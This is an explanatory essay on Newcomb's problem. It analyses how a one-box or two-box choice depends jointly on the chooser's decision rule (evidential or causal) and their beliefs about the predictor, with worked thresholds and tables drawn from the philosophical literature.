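# What a choice in Newcomb's problem reveals: beliefs about the predictor and the rule for choosing

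## Newcomb's problem, and why one choice fits more than one rule

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb came up with it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A person stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record examined the person and predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The person knows the setup but not which prediction the predictor made.

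| Payoff in dollars | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about what to do here. One-boxers point out that almost everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while almost everyone who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. Whatever the friend saw, they would advise taking both. Two-boxers also argue that the one-boxers' better record doesn't show that their choice made them richer, just as flying business class doesn't make people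 rich, even though business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers.

Most writers take the choice between one-boxing and two-boxing as a sign of which theory of rational choice a person follows. That inference requires a premise about what the chooser believes, which the usual statement of the problem stipulates. Neal (2026) lists the stipulations in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the person starts to deliberate. The person has plenty of time to think, cares only about the money from this single round, and values every extra dollar equally. The person also believes all of this, on evidence good enough to ignore the chance of being wrong about the set-up. Neal points out that Nozick explicitly declined to consider influence running backwards in time.

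People who hear the story may not accept these stipulations, and Neal allows that some participant might hold delusional beliefs about the set-up. Someone who suspects that their choice can affect the prediction already made is not facing the problem Nozick had in mind, but an observer who sees only which boxes they take can't tell.

### The two rules

A decision rule turns an agent's beliefs and values into a choice. The two main candidates are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Under both, the agent calculates the expected value of each option, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, and takes the option with the highest expected value. The rules differ in which probabilities they use as weights.

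An evidential agent weighs outcomes by their probability given that it performs the act:

V(act) = P(full | act) × (payoff if the box is full) + P(empty | act) × (payoff if the box is empty)

Here P(full | one-boxing) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full on the supposition that it does in fact one-box. A causal agent weighs outcomes by what it believes the act would bring about:

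U(act) = P(full if act) × (payoff if the box is full) + P(empty if act) × (payoff if the box is empty)

Here P(full if one-boxing) is the agent's credence that the box would be full if the agent one-boxed. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, traces the second formula to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. They used V for how welcome the news of an act would be and U for how well the act serves the agent's goals.

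Schwarz uses an example from history to separate "given that" from "if it were", which can sound alike. Suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944. Hitler never used any, so something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Now ask what would have happened if Germany had built them. Hitler would probably have used them, and the war might have gone the other way. In the first case, one adds the supposition to everything one knows and works out what else must be true. In the second, one keeps history the same up to the change and works out what would have followed. An evidential agent supposes its own act in the first way. If it one-boxes, it is the sort of agent that one-boxes, and the predictor probably noticed. A causal agent supposes its act in the second way, so whatever it chooses, the box still contains what the predictor put in it.

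The two suppositions usually give the same numbers. A student who is 90 per cent confident of passing if they study and 20 per cent confident if they don't has the same reason to study under both rules, because studying is a sign of passing only because it helps the student pass. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that the rules agree whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it.

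Evidential and causal agents can choose differently when an act is correlated with an outcome but does not cause it. Schwarz uses the old tobacco-industry story in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who believes the story might put the chance of cancer at 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. If cancer counts as −10 and the pleasure of smoking as +1, an evidential agent, on a plain reading of its rule, scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, and gives up cigarettes. A causal agent with the same beliefs goes on smoking. In Newcomb's problem, the person's state at the time of the examination corresponds to the gene, because it influences both the prediction and the choice.

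Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, such as in the predictor. An FDT agent also one-boxes when the predictor is reliable, so one-boxing would not show that someone follows EDT, even if they believed the whole story.

To work out what a choice reveals, it helps to represent the agent's rule and its beliefs separately. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes decision theorists for calling their probabilities subjective but writing formulas that don't distinguish what the agent believes from what is true. Sjölander gives each agent two variables, one for the rule it follows and one for its private model of the world, and the act depends on both. Someone trying to infer the rule from the act therefore has one observation and two unknowns.

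### How reliable the predictor must seem to an evidential agent

Write M for the million, T for the thousand, and r for the predictor's reliability, meaning the probability that the prediction is correct given the choice made. For an evidential agent that accepts r as its own credence, the formula becomes:

V(one-boxing) = rM

V(two-boxing) = (1 − r)M + T

The agent one-boxes when the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing, which rearranges to (2r − 1)M > T, or r > 1/2 + T/(2M). With the standard payoffs the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Neal derives the same figure and notes that it rises slowly as the prizes get closer in size. If M is only ten times T, any r above 0.55 is enough.

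Nozick presumed that with a reliability of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. An evidential agent would take one, since it expects 600,000 dollars from one-boxing and 401,000 from two-boxing. Neal disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would still take one box. Neither offers data. If Nozick is right, people who one-box at 0.99 would two-box at 0.6, so they either discount the stated reliability heavily or follow a rule other than the evidential one.

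The probability gap, 2r − 1, is the probability of the million given one-boxing, r, minus its probability given two-boxing, 1 − r. A reliability of 0.99 gives a gap of 0.98, and a reliability of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, gives a gap of zero.

Reliability here has to mean the predictor's accuracy given each choice, because the gap depends on that and not on overall accuracy. Neal discusses an argument by Isaac Levi that relies on this distinction. Suppose 99 people in 100 one-box and the predictor predicts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but the million is in the box whatever anyone chooses. The gap is therefore zero, and an evidential agent that knows the method takes both boxes. When reliability differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the gap is the sum of the two reliabilities minus one, which here is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

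Neal insists that the r in the formula is also the agent's own credence, conditional on everything it knows about itself. A person may accept that the predictor is right about nearly everyone and still not expect it to be right in their own case.

### How much belief in influence a causal agent needs

In the standard version, a causal agent is certain that nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let q be its credence that the box is full. Then U(one-boxing) is qM and U(two-boxing) is qM + T, so two-boxing has the higher utility by exactly T, whatever q is. Neither formula includes r. Weirich argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes, however certain the prediction was. Some people feel that a perfect predictor must change the result, since the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand.

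All of this depends on the agent being certain that the choice does not influence the prediction. Schwarz calls this absence of influence crucial to understanding the problem, and his agent is certain of it. Sjölander proves that a CDT agent two-boxes, given two assumptions. The first is that the act has no effect on the prediction, which he defends on the ground that the prediction comes first. The second is that the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof fails without the second assumption, because a CDT agent acts on the model it has. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, point out that philosophers state CDT in terms of what the agent believes about causal dependence, and that if declining the thousand caused the predictor to have put the million in the box, CDT and EDT would both favour one-boxing.

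Lewis's 1981 version of the causal rule shows what happens in between. The agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about how the things it cares about depend on its act, works out what each act is worth under each hypothesis, and averages. For Newcomb's problem three hypotheses are enough: that the choice fixes the contents with reliability r, that the box is full regardless, and that it is empty regardless. Give the first a credence of c. Of the remaining 1 − c, let a share q go to the box being full. Then:

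U(one-boxing) = c × rM + (1 − c) × qM

U(two-boxing) = c × (1 − r)M + (1 − c) × qM + T

The terms in q are the same on both lines and cancel, so the agent one-boxes when c(2r − 1)M > T. With the standard payoffs and r = 0.99, the agent one-boxes if its credence in influence is above 0.00102, or about 1 in 980. If the agent thinks the influence works with a reliability of only 0.9, its credence must be above 1 in 800. At 0.6, it must be above 1 in 200, which is still low.

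The suspicion can take several forms, including backward causation, cheating with the boxes, and the possibility that the agent is a simulation run by the predictor. Jim Holt gave an example of the first in his Slate column *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He wrote that he would certainly take both boxes against a human predictor who relied on statistics about women, left-handers and Republicans. Against a genie, a god or a true clairvoyant, he would probably take one, for fear that his choice might affect the prediction through backward causation or "timeless omniscience". Holt did not say how likely he thought this was, but a causal agent would need a probability only slightly above one in a thousand to take one box. A single theory, combined with different beliefs about the two kinds of predictor, explains his two answers at least as well as two theories would.

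### Four agents

The table compares four agents facing the standard payoffs. Any agent that believes the contents are independent of its choice gives even odds that the box is full.

| Rule | Belief about the predictor | Expected dollars, one-boxing | Expected dollars, two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Reliability r = 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |
| Evidential | Reliability r = 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
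| Causal | No influence, c = 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 | Both boxes |
| Causal | Influence with credence c = 0.5, at r = 0.99 | 745,000 | 256,000 | One box |

The first and third agents are the textbook pair. The evidential agent with r = 0.5 thinks the predictor is no more accurate than a coin toss. It computes the same two figures as the textbook causal agent and takes both boxes. The causal agent with c = 0.5 thinks its choice is as likely as not to fix the contents. It averages 990,000 with 500,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 with 501,000 for two-boxing, so it takes one box. Sorting the four agents by their choices therefore puts one evidential and one causal agent in each group.

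The even odds are only for convenience. A causal agent with c = 0 that expects the predictor to have foreseen its two-boxing might put the chance of a full box at 0.01, and so expect 10,000 dollars from one-boxing and 11,000 from two-boxing. It expects much less money than it would at even odds, but still prefers two-boxing by the same 1,000 dollars.

### What changing the payoffs can measure

Offering the choice many times with different sums can reveal more than one bit of information about the agent. The evidential agent with r = 0.99 and the causal agent with c = 0.5 both take one box at the standard payoffs. But if M stays at a million dollars and the visible sum T rises, the evidential agent switches to two boxes when T passes 980,000 dollars, and the causal agent switches when T passes 490,000.

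They carry the size of the probability gap, g. For an evidential agent, g is P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing), which equals 2r − 1. For a causal agent, g is P(full if one-boxing) − P(full if two-boxing), which equals c(2r − 1). In both cases, two-boxing brings a sure extra T and gives up gM in expectation, so the agent one-boxes exactly when gM > T, or g > T/M. Sjölander proves the evidential case in an appendix, with the same threshold, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The causal case is the calculation with c given earlier.

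An evidential agent and a causal agent with equal gaps therefore make the same choice for every M and every T. For example, an evidential agent that puts the predictor's reliability at 0.745 has a gap of 0.49, the same as the causal agent with c = 0.5, and also switches at 490,000 dollars. At the standard payoffs, both agents expect 745,000 dollars from one box and 256,000 from two, so asking them to name a price for their place in the game would not distinguish them. Changing the prizes, for instance by adding a bonus for fooling the predictor, would not distinguish them either. Both agents think the box is full with probability 0.745 if they take one box and 0.255 if they take two, so they calculate the same expected amounts whatever sums an experimenter attaches to the four outcomes. The evidential agent treats the 0.49 as evidence about the box, while the causal agent treats it as influence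 over the box, and changing the payoffs does not affect that difference.

An invented example shows the method's use and its limit. Suppose that some people take both boxes at the standard payoffs but switch to one when the visible sum falls to a single dollar, while others take one box at the standard payoffs but switch to two when it rises to 900,000. Taken at face value, the two-boxers' choices imply a gap between one in a million and one in a thousand. If they are causal agents, they assign a small probability to their choice making a difference, less than about 1 in 980 for an influence with a reliability of 0.99. If they are evidential agents, they put the predictor's reliability between 0.5000005 and 0.5005, which would be peculiar given an excellent record. The causal reading is much more natural, but it relies on a judgement about which beliefs a sane person would hold, not on the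 choices alone.

The one-boxers who switch to taking both boxes at 900,000 dollars have a gap below 0.9, so any evidential agents among them must believe that the predictor's reliability is below 0.95. An evidential agent that believed it was 0.99 would have kept taking one box until 980,000 dollars.

A person with no odd beliefs can also switch in this way if they are torn between the two rules. Suppose they accept r, deny any influence, and give the evidential calculation a weight of w and the causal one a weight of 1 − w. One-boxing is better by (2r − 1)M − T on the evidential calculation and worse by T on the causal one, so its weighted advantage is w(2r − 1)M − T. The person one-boxes when this is positive, which is the causal agent's condition with w in place of c. Someone who gives EDT a weight of 0.3 will therefore switch at the same sum of money as a committed causal agent with a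 credence of 0.3 in influence.

The method also assumes that the agent values the millionth dollar as much as the first. Neal builds this assumption into the problem and remarks that, for anyone with different tastes, one can adjust the amounts until the ratios come out right. That requires knowing the person's tastes first. Most people would feel the loss of a guaranteed $400,000 more keenly than a calculation that weights every dollar equally allows, whether evidential or causal, and they would probably switch to two boxes earlier than their gap alone implies. An experimenter who ignored this would underestimate the gap.

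### Doubt must be almost total, belief in influence need only be slight

At the standard payoffs, a causal agent needs a much smaller change in belief to take one box than an evidential agent needs to take both. Suppose an evidential agent starts from a reliability of 0.99 and then comes to doubt the predictor, with credence d that the prediction is no better than a coin toss. Its gap shrinks from 0.98 to 0.98(1 − d), and it takes both boxes only when the gap falls below 0.001, which requires d to exceed 0.99898. Even if it is 99 per cent sure that the prediction is no better than a coin toss, it still takes one box. A causal agent switches to one box once it is a little more than 0.1 per cent sure that its choice fixes the contents.

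Both figures come from the same inequality, which sets the threshold for one-boxing at 1 part in 980. The evidential agent one-boxes if its trust in the predictor reaches that threshold, and the causal agent one-boxes if its belief that its choice has influence reaches it. The textbook evidential agent starts far above the threshold, while the textbook causal agent starts at zero, just below it.

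This affects how much each choice is worth as evidence. At the standard payoffs, two-boxing is fairly strong evidence that the chooser is not an evidential agent, since an evidential agent two-boxes only if it thinks the predictor is close to useless, even though the story describes it as nearly infallible. One-boxing is much weaker evidence that the chooser is not a causal agent. A causal agent will also one-box if it sees more than a one in a thousand chance that its choice somehow affects what is in the opaque box, and few people who have just heard about such a predictor could honestly put the chance lower than that. How much weaker the evidence is depends on how common such suspicions are among choosers, which can't be calculated from the payoffs.

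However, the lopsidedness comes from the payoffs, not the rules. The next table keeps the million fixed and varies the visible sum. Doubt again means credence that the prediction is a coin toss rather than 0.99 reliable, and influence has that same 0.99 reliability.

| Visible sum in dollars | Reliability above which an evidential agent takes one box | Doubt above which an evidential agent takes both | Belief in influence above which a causal agent takes one |
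|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000005 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 90% | 10% |
| 490,000 | 0.745 | 50% | 50% |
| 900,000 | 0.95 | 8% | 92% |

When the visible box holds 490,000 dollars, an evidential agent needs as strong a belief to take both boxes as a causal agent needs to take only one. Above that amount, the causal agent needs the stronger belief. At 900,000 dollars, an evidential agent needs only an 8 per cent suspicion that the predictor is guessing to take both boxes, so two-boxing is very weak evidence against EDT. One-boxing is much better evidence against CDT, because a causal agent would have to be about 92 per cent sure that its choice fixes what is in the opaque box.

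An experimenter can use this by choosing the visible sum. A small sum makes two-boxing hard to explain with EDT, and a large one makes one-boxing hard to explain with CDT. Neither sum rules the theory out, because an agent with more extreme beliefs could still follow it and make that choice. For example, when the visible sum is 900,000 dollars, a causal agent that is 95 per cent sure of its influence over the box still takes one box, as does an evidential agent that trusts the predictor.

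## An evidential agent that doubts the predictor

An evidential agent that thinks the predictor is guessing takes both boxes. There is a good argument that this shouldn't trouble anyone who infers rules from choices. Whoever poses Newcomb's problem also specifies what the chooser believes, so a person who doubts the predictor is answering a different question. Under Neal's conditions, participants accept the predictor's stated reliability as their own credence, whatever else they know about themselves, such as that they live in Paris, have a headache or hated their decision theory course. He allows for a few deluded participants, but none of them can be people who follow one of the rules under test. If r is 0.9 for everyone who does follow one of those rules, the evidential agents take one box, and anyone who takes both follows some other rule.

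An evidential agent's choice follows from the beliefs in the story, but an actual person may not believe that the predictor is reliable, even when told so. Their choice alone therefore doesn't settle which rule they follow. Nozick went through the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* about the problem, and discussed them in 1974 in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Thirteen readers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more thought that the predictor could not exist. These 17 rejected the question, so their answers don't suggest that they were causal agents. Another 37 favoured taking both boxes, but the count doesn't show how many of them trusted the predictor.

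A doubter might suspect that the game is a trick, believe the game is honest but the predictor's record is worse than claimed, or accept the record but deny that it applies to them. These doubts affect an evidential agent in very different ways.

### Suspecting a trick or a poor record

Faking a predictor's record is easier than predicting what people will do, and experimenters have faked one. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choices, but as Neal notes, the program did not exist.

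How much a suspicion matters depends on the trick the agent suspects. Suppose an evidential agent is 99 per cent sure that nobody ever puts a million dollars in the box, and otherwise trusts the predictor at r = 0.99. It expects 9,900 dollars from one-boxing and 1,100 from two-boxing, so it still takes one box. Suspecting that the host secretly fills the box for people likely to take both has a larger effect. With the same 0.99 reliability, this trick gives a probability gap of −0.98, whereas a box that is always empty gives a gap of zero. An evidential agent that is 50 per cent sure of this trick takes both boxes.

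At the standard payoffs, an evidential agent favours one-boxing if it thinks the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005, so doubts about a predictor with an honest record of success rarely justify two-boxing. Suppose an agent starts out giving the predictor one chance in a million of having a reliability of 0.99, and otherwise assumes that it tosses a coin. The skilled predictor is 1.98 times as likely as the coin to get any one choice right, so ten correct predictions in a row multiply the odds of skill by about 926. The agent's credence in the predictor's skill is then about 0.0009, which is just too low for one-boxing, but an eleventh success makes it high enough. The agent must also believe that it has seen a fair sample, because among 1,024 people tossing coins, one on average will get ten predictions right, and a dishonest host could introduce only that one.

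### Right nine times in ten, and no use

An agent may also learn very little from a predictor's good overall record about how well it predicts one of the two choices. According to Neal, Levi argued in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978) that the problem has no determinate solution if the story fixes only the predictor's overall accuracy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 players take both boxes and 100 take one. Each predictor in the table predicts 900 of the 1,000 players correctly.

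| Predictor | Two-boxers it gets right | One-boxers it gets right | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts two-boxing for everyone | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Recognizes a few one-boxers | 891 of 900 | 9 of 100 | 0.08 |
| Equally good with both groups | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 0.80 |

In a recollection that Neal quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker says he at first imagined a predictor that predicts everyone will take both boxes. He assumed that almost everyone would, so the predictor would be right about 90 per cent of the time. He later accepted that he was wrong about what people choose. But an evidential agent who shared his first impression would have taken both boxes without doubting the 90 per cent figure.

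A predictor needs only a little skill at recognizing the rarer choice to change this. Against the predictor that recognizes only 9 one-boxers in 100, an evidential agent expects 90,000 dollars from one-boxing and 11,000 from two-boxing. Neal deals with Levi's point by requiring equal reliability for both choices. That makes the problem definite, but a person who hears "90 per cent accurate" may still picture the same predictor as Stalnaker.

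An evidential agent may one-box even if the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, as long as the agent doesn't know what that prediction is. Neal describes a predictor that finds out what most people choose and predicts it for everybody. Suppose participants learn that 90 per cent of people choose alike, but not which choice they make. A participant who starts from even odds on which choice is more common, and who sees themselves as typical, should treat their own choice as a sample of one that has a 90 per cent chance of matching the majority. They should therefore be 90 per cent confident that the box is full if they one-box, but only 10 per cent confident if they two-box, which is a gap of 0.8. Someone who already knows that most people two-box has a gap of zero, although they face the same predictor and may follow the same rule.

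### A record built on other people

The economist William Bamberger objected more generally, in a letter in Gardner's column, that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs open to one individual. Neal observes that if the predictor is right about 90 per cent of people, you might think some unusual trait puts you among the other 10 per cent. This is harder to believe if the predictor is wrong about only 0.01 per cent.

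Merely feeling unusual leaves most people's gap well above 0.001, but knowing what the predictor relied on can reduce it to zero. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. A philosophy graduate student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. Viger and his co-authors favour one-boxing and seem to be making fun of her. But she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. An evidential agent in her position takes both boxes because it trusts Cassandra.

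Randomizing can have the same effect. In another of Neal's examples, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor always knows which group a participant is in. It predicts correctly for 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor expects one-boxing, so the box is full whichever choice the randomizing produces.

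*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) proves that, on its account of counterfactual reasoning, the preferred choice depends on the player's prior about the predictor's data. A player who expects the data to leave the predictor too uncertain prefers two-boxing, while one who thinks the data make it almost omniscient prefers one-boxing. Reuben Stern suggests a reason to expect uncertainty. According to Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, he thinks rational choosers should regard themselves as among the few whom the predictor can't foresee. An evidential agent that believes this of itself takes both boxes.

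### Can anyone believe the whole story?

Some philosophers think no coherent set of beliefs fits Newcomb's problem. If they are right, anyone who answers has changed the story in some way, and an observer needs to know how.

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, held that no conceivable situation has all the features that readers naturally take the story to have. The difficulty is explaining the predictor's success. According to Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Mackie thought that one-boxing would be justified if the choice caused the earlier prediction, but most versions rule that out. It also doesn't help to suppose that people's characters already determine what they will do. Neal reports that Mackie thought it pointless, in that case, to ask what they should choose, though he was less strict about characters that leave some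 room for choice.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, compares the problem to Escher's impossible staircase, an analogy he takes from Richard Jeffrey. The predictor's success is usually explained by saying that the person's brain state when examined causes both the prediction and the choice. Slezak objects that the brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision. If the predictor used an earlier state, the person could still decide differently, and if it used the later one, causation would have to run backwards. He concludes that people in Newcomb's problem are playing a game against themselves, which the predictor disguises, and that neither choice is right.

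This would be a serious problem for a predictor that never fails. But Slezak's predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, and an evidential agent needs it to be right only slightly more than half the time. Even if many people changed their minds after the examination, the earlier brain state would still be informative enough. Maitzen and Wilson claim that a hidden regress stops anyone from understanding the problem at any level of reliability. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against them and Slezak. Even if nobody fully understands the problem, people do choose when asked, and they have some expectation about the box when they do.

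José Luis Bermúdez's argument, in the collection that Gallow reviews, also applies to predictors of modest reliability. It relies on the tickle defence. In the smoking story, the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence that they have the gene, and smoking adds no more. Bermúdez thinks that a person in any realistic version of Newcomb's problem can likewise learn what bears on the prediction before they choose. Their choice then gives them no new evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential agent takes both boxes.

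One objection is that people don't always know their own motives. Bermúdez replies, in a passage quoted on the blog thiagovscoelho, that a person must know their own probabilities and values to see that the two rules conflict, and without that knowledge they don't face the dilemma. I think Neal has a better objection, which is that people with the same beliefs and desires can still follow different decision rules. The common cause might influence which rule a person follows, and they wouldn't discover this by examining their desires. Decades of disagreement about Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people do differ in this way. Even so, an evidential agent that is certain of its own rule, and thinks the predictor looked only at people's rules, would learn nothing more about the prediction from acting, so it would take both boxes.

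### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Bermúdez challenged his opponents to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal responds with a predictor that uses only ordinary statistics. It sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It first runs trial games with other people to find out how often each category one-boxes. Because it has no real track record at that stage, it must invent one, perhaps by bribing people to say that it predicted them correctly, so anyone in the trials who doubted its record would be right.

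The categories don't have to be very informative. In one invented example, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent one-box, and the rest to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor assumes everyone makes the majority choice in their category, it is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one, its reliability is 0.770 for both choices. In another example, with three categories, the reliability is 0.707. If all the one-boxers belong to a tenth of the population, and 40 per cent of that tenth one-box, the reliability can reach 0.941.

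After their experiment, Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule, applied to their subjects' earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal cautions that they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones. However, its accuracy could fall a great deal and still exceed 0.5005.

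A participant's beliefs about such a predictor should depend on how much they know. Someone who doesn't know their category, and has no other relevant information, should accept the stated reliability. Someone who knows their category and how often the predictor expects its members to one-box has a gap of zero, like the philosophy student. If someone knows their category but not what its members tend to do, their own choice is evidence about people like them, and so about the prediction.

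Neal calculates what these people should believe when the stated reliability is 0.7. If there are two equally large categories and the participant has no opinion about how they differ, the answer is still 0.7. If one category contains 80 per cent of people and the other 20 per cent, a participant with no opinion about how people choose should put the reliability at about 0.72 if they are in the larger category and 0.63 if they are in the smaller. Stronger opinions can shift the figures further. In his least favourable two-category example, someone in the smaller category should put the probability of a correct prediction at 0.769 if they one-box and 0.287 if they two-box. They therefore think the box is probably full either way, and the probability that it is full is only 0.056 higher if they one-box.

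Participants also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't, and Neal considers this the biggest threat to his case. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor foresaw it. In one of his examples, the stated reliability is again 0.7, but people with a private trait shared by a fifth of participants should lower it to about 0.56. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret. Neal leaves open whether anyone could run the game properly in practice, and claims only that it is easy to imagine without anything fantastic. That is enough to answer Mackie, but it answers Bermúdez only for participants who don't know too much about themselves or the method.

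### Which doubts are strong enough

Mackie reduced the million to 10,000 dollars because he found it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. With 1,000 dollars in the visible box, an evidential agent then takes one box only if the gap is above 0.1, compared with 0.001 at the standard payoffs. The next table applies both thresholds to some of the beliefs described above.

| What the evidential agent believes | Probability gap | Choice if the hidden prize is 1,000,000 | Choice if the hidden prize is 10,000 |
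|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.99, but 95% sure that nobody ever fills the box | 0.049 | One box | Both boxes |
| The predictor recognizes only 9 one-boxers in 100 | 0.08 | One box | Both boxes |
| r = 0.56, because of an unusual private trait | 0.12 | One box | One box |
| The box is probably full either way, as in Neal's least favourable example | 0.056 | One box | Both boxes |
| 50% sure that the host rewards expected two-boxers | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
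| Knows what the predictor expects of their category | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |

An evidential agent needs less doubt to take both boxes when the predictor is less reliable to begin with. In Gallow's version of the problem, the predictor's reliability is 0.6, which gives a gap of 0.2. If the hidden prize is 10,000 dollars, the agent takes both boxes once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the predictor is guessing. If the prize is a million dollars, it would have to be more than 99.5 per cent sure.

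Even at the standard payoffs, two-boxing is weaker evidence against EDT than these figures imply, because an evidential agent can also take both boxes when it trusts the predictor and thinks it knows the prediction. The philosophy student could tell an experimenter that Cassandra was 99 per cent accurate and still take both boxes as an evidential agent. To find out why, the experimenter would have to ask her how likely the opaque box was to be full if she took only that box, and how likely if she took both.

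## A causal agent that believes the choice influences the prediction

A causal agent takes both boxes only because it believes that its choice does not affect the prediction. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The graph for the standard version of Newcomb's problem has one arrow from the choice to the payout and another from the prediction to the payout. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, draws this graph and then adds an arrow from the choice to the prediction. He writes that nobody has ever doubted that one-boxing is right when that arrow is included. The philosopher Huw Price told the New Statesman (2025) much the same.

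One-boxing is therefore no evidence that a chooser doesn't follow CDT if the chooser believes the choice influences the prediction. At the standard payoffs, a credence just above 0.001 in that influence is enough for a causal agent to take one box. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that a causal agent still needs this belief to take one box, while an evidential agent would do so without it.

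The order of the prediction and the choice matters less than it seems. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne note, David Lewis observed in 1979 that the predictor could just as well guess a choice the player has already made. Telling the story with the prediction first is just a quick way to rule out most kinds of influence. A player may still suspect that the host tampers with the box afterwards, think that the decision was already under way when the predictor examined the player, or believe that causes can come after their effects.

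### Changing the box after the choice

In lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, a wise-looking man runs the game from a booth at a county fair. Most people who watched him succeed again and again would probably suspect a hidden compartment long before backward causation. According to Neal, Phyllis McKay wondered in 2004 whether a player facing a perfect predictor might conclude that the choice affects the earlier prediction, but she decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered the possibility of cheating instead.

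*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a mechanism by which the choice would affect what the agent gets from the opaque box. That box contains $1,000,000, but lifting the lid of the other box releases a trapdoor 99 times in 100, and the million drops out of reach. A causal agent expects $1,000,000 from the opaque box alone and $11,000 from both, so it leaves the $1,000 in the other box. If the agent only suspects that there is such a trapdoor, and otherwise thinks the contents are fixed, a credence of about 1 in 990 in the trapdoor is enough for it to make the same choice.

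The choice may influence the prediction even if the host doesn't cheat. In Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the predictor moves before the player about half the time and after the player the rest of the time. A causal agent that knew only this would have a credence of about 0.5 that its choice influences the prediction, and would take one box. But a Metapredictor with an excellent record also tells the player that either the player will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the player will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

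This makes the causal agent's belief in influence depend on what it expects itself to do. If it expects to one-box, it concludes that the contents are already settled, which is a reason to take both boxes, but if it expects to two-box, it concludes that the predictor has not yet moved, which is a reason to take one. If the agent trusts the Metapredictor completely, and a predictor that moves after the choice always matches it, the agent prefers one box as long as it sees more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will take two.

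### A decision that comes before the prediction

Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976. He changed his mind while keeping CDT, by distinguishing the act of taking the boxes from the decision that produces it. By the decision, he means the agent's whole state of belief, desire and intention.

He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person 10,000 dollars for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A machine reads the person's intention at midnight, and the scientist pays based on that reading, whether or not the person drinks. Someone who puts off the decision until noon has no reason to drink, because the machine has already read the intention. But if the person decides before midnight to drink, and refuses to reconsider, that decision causes both the reading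 and the drinking, and 10,000 dollars is worth a few hours of sickness.

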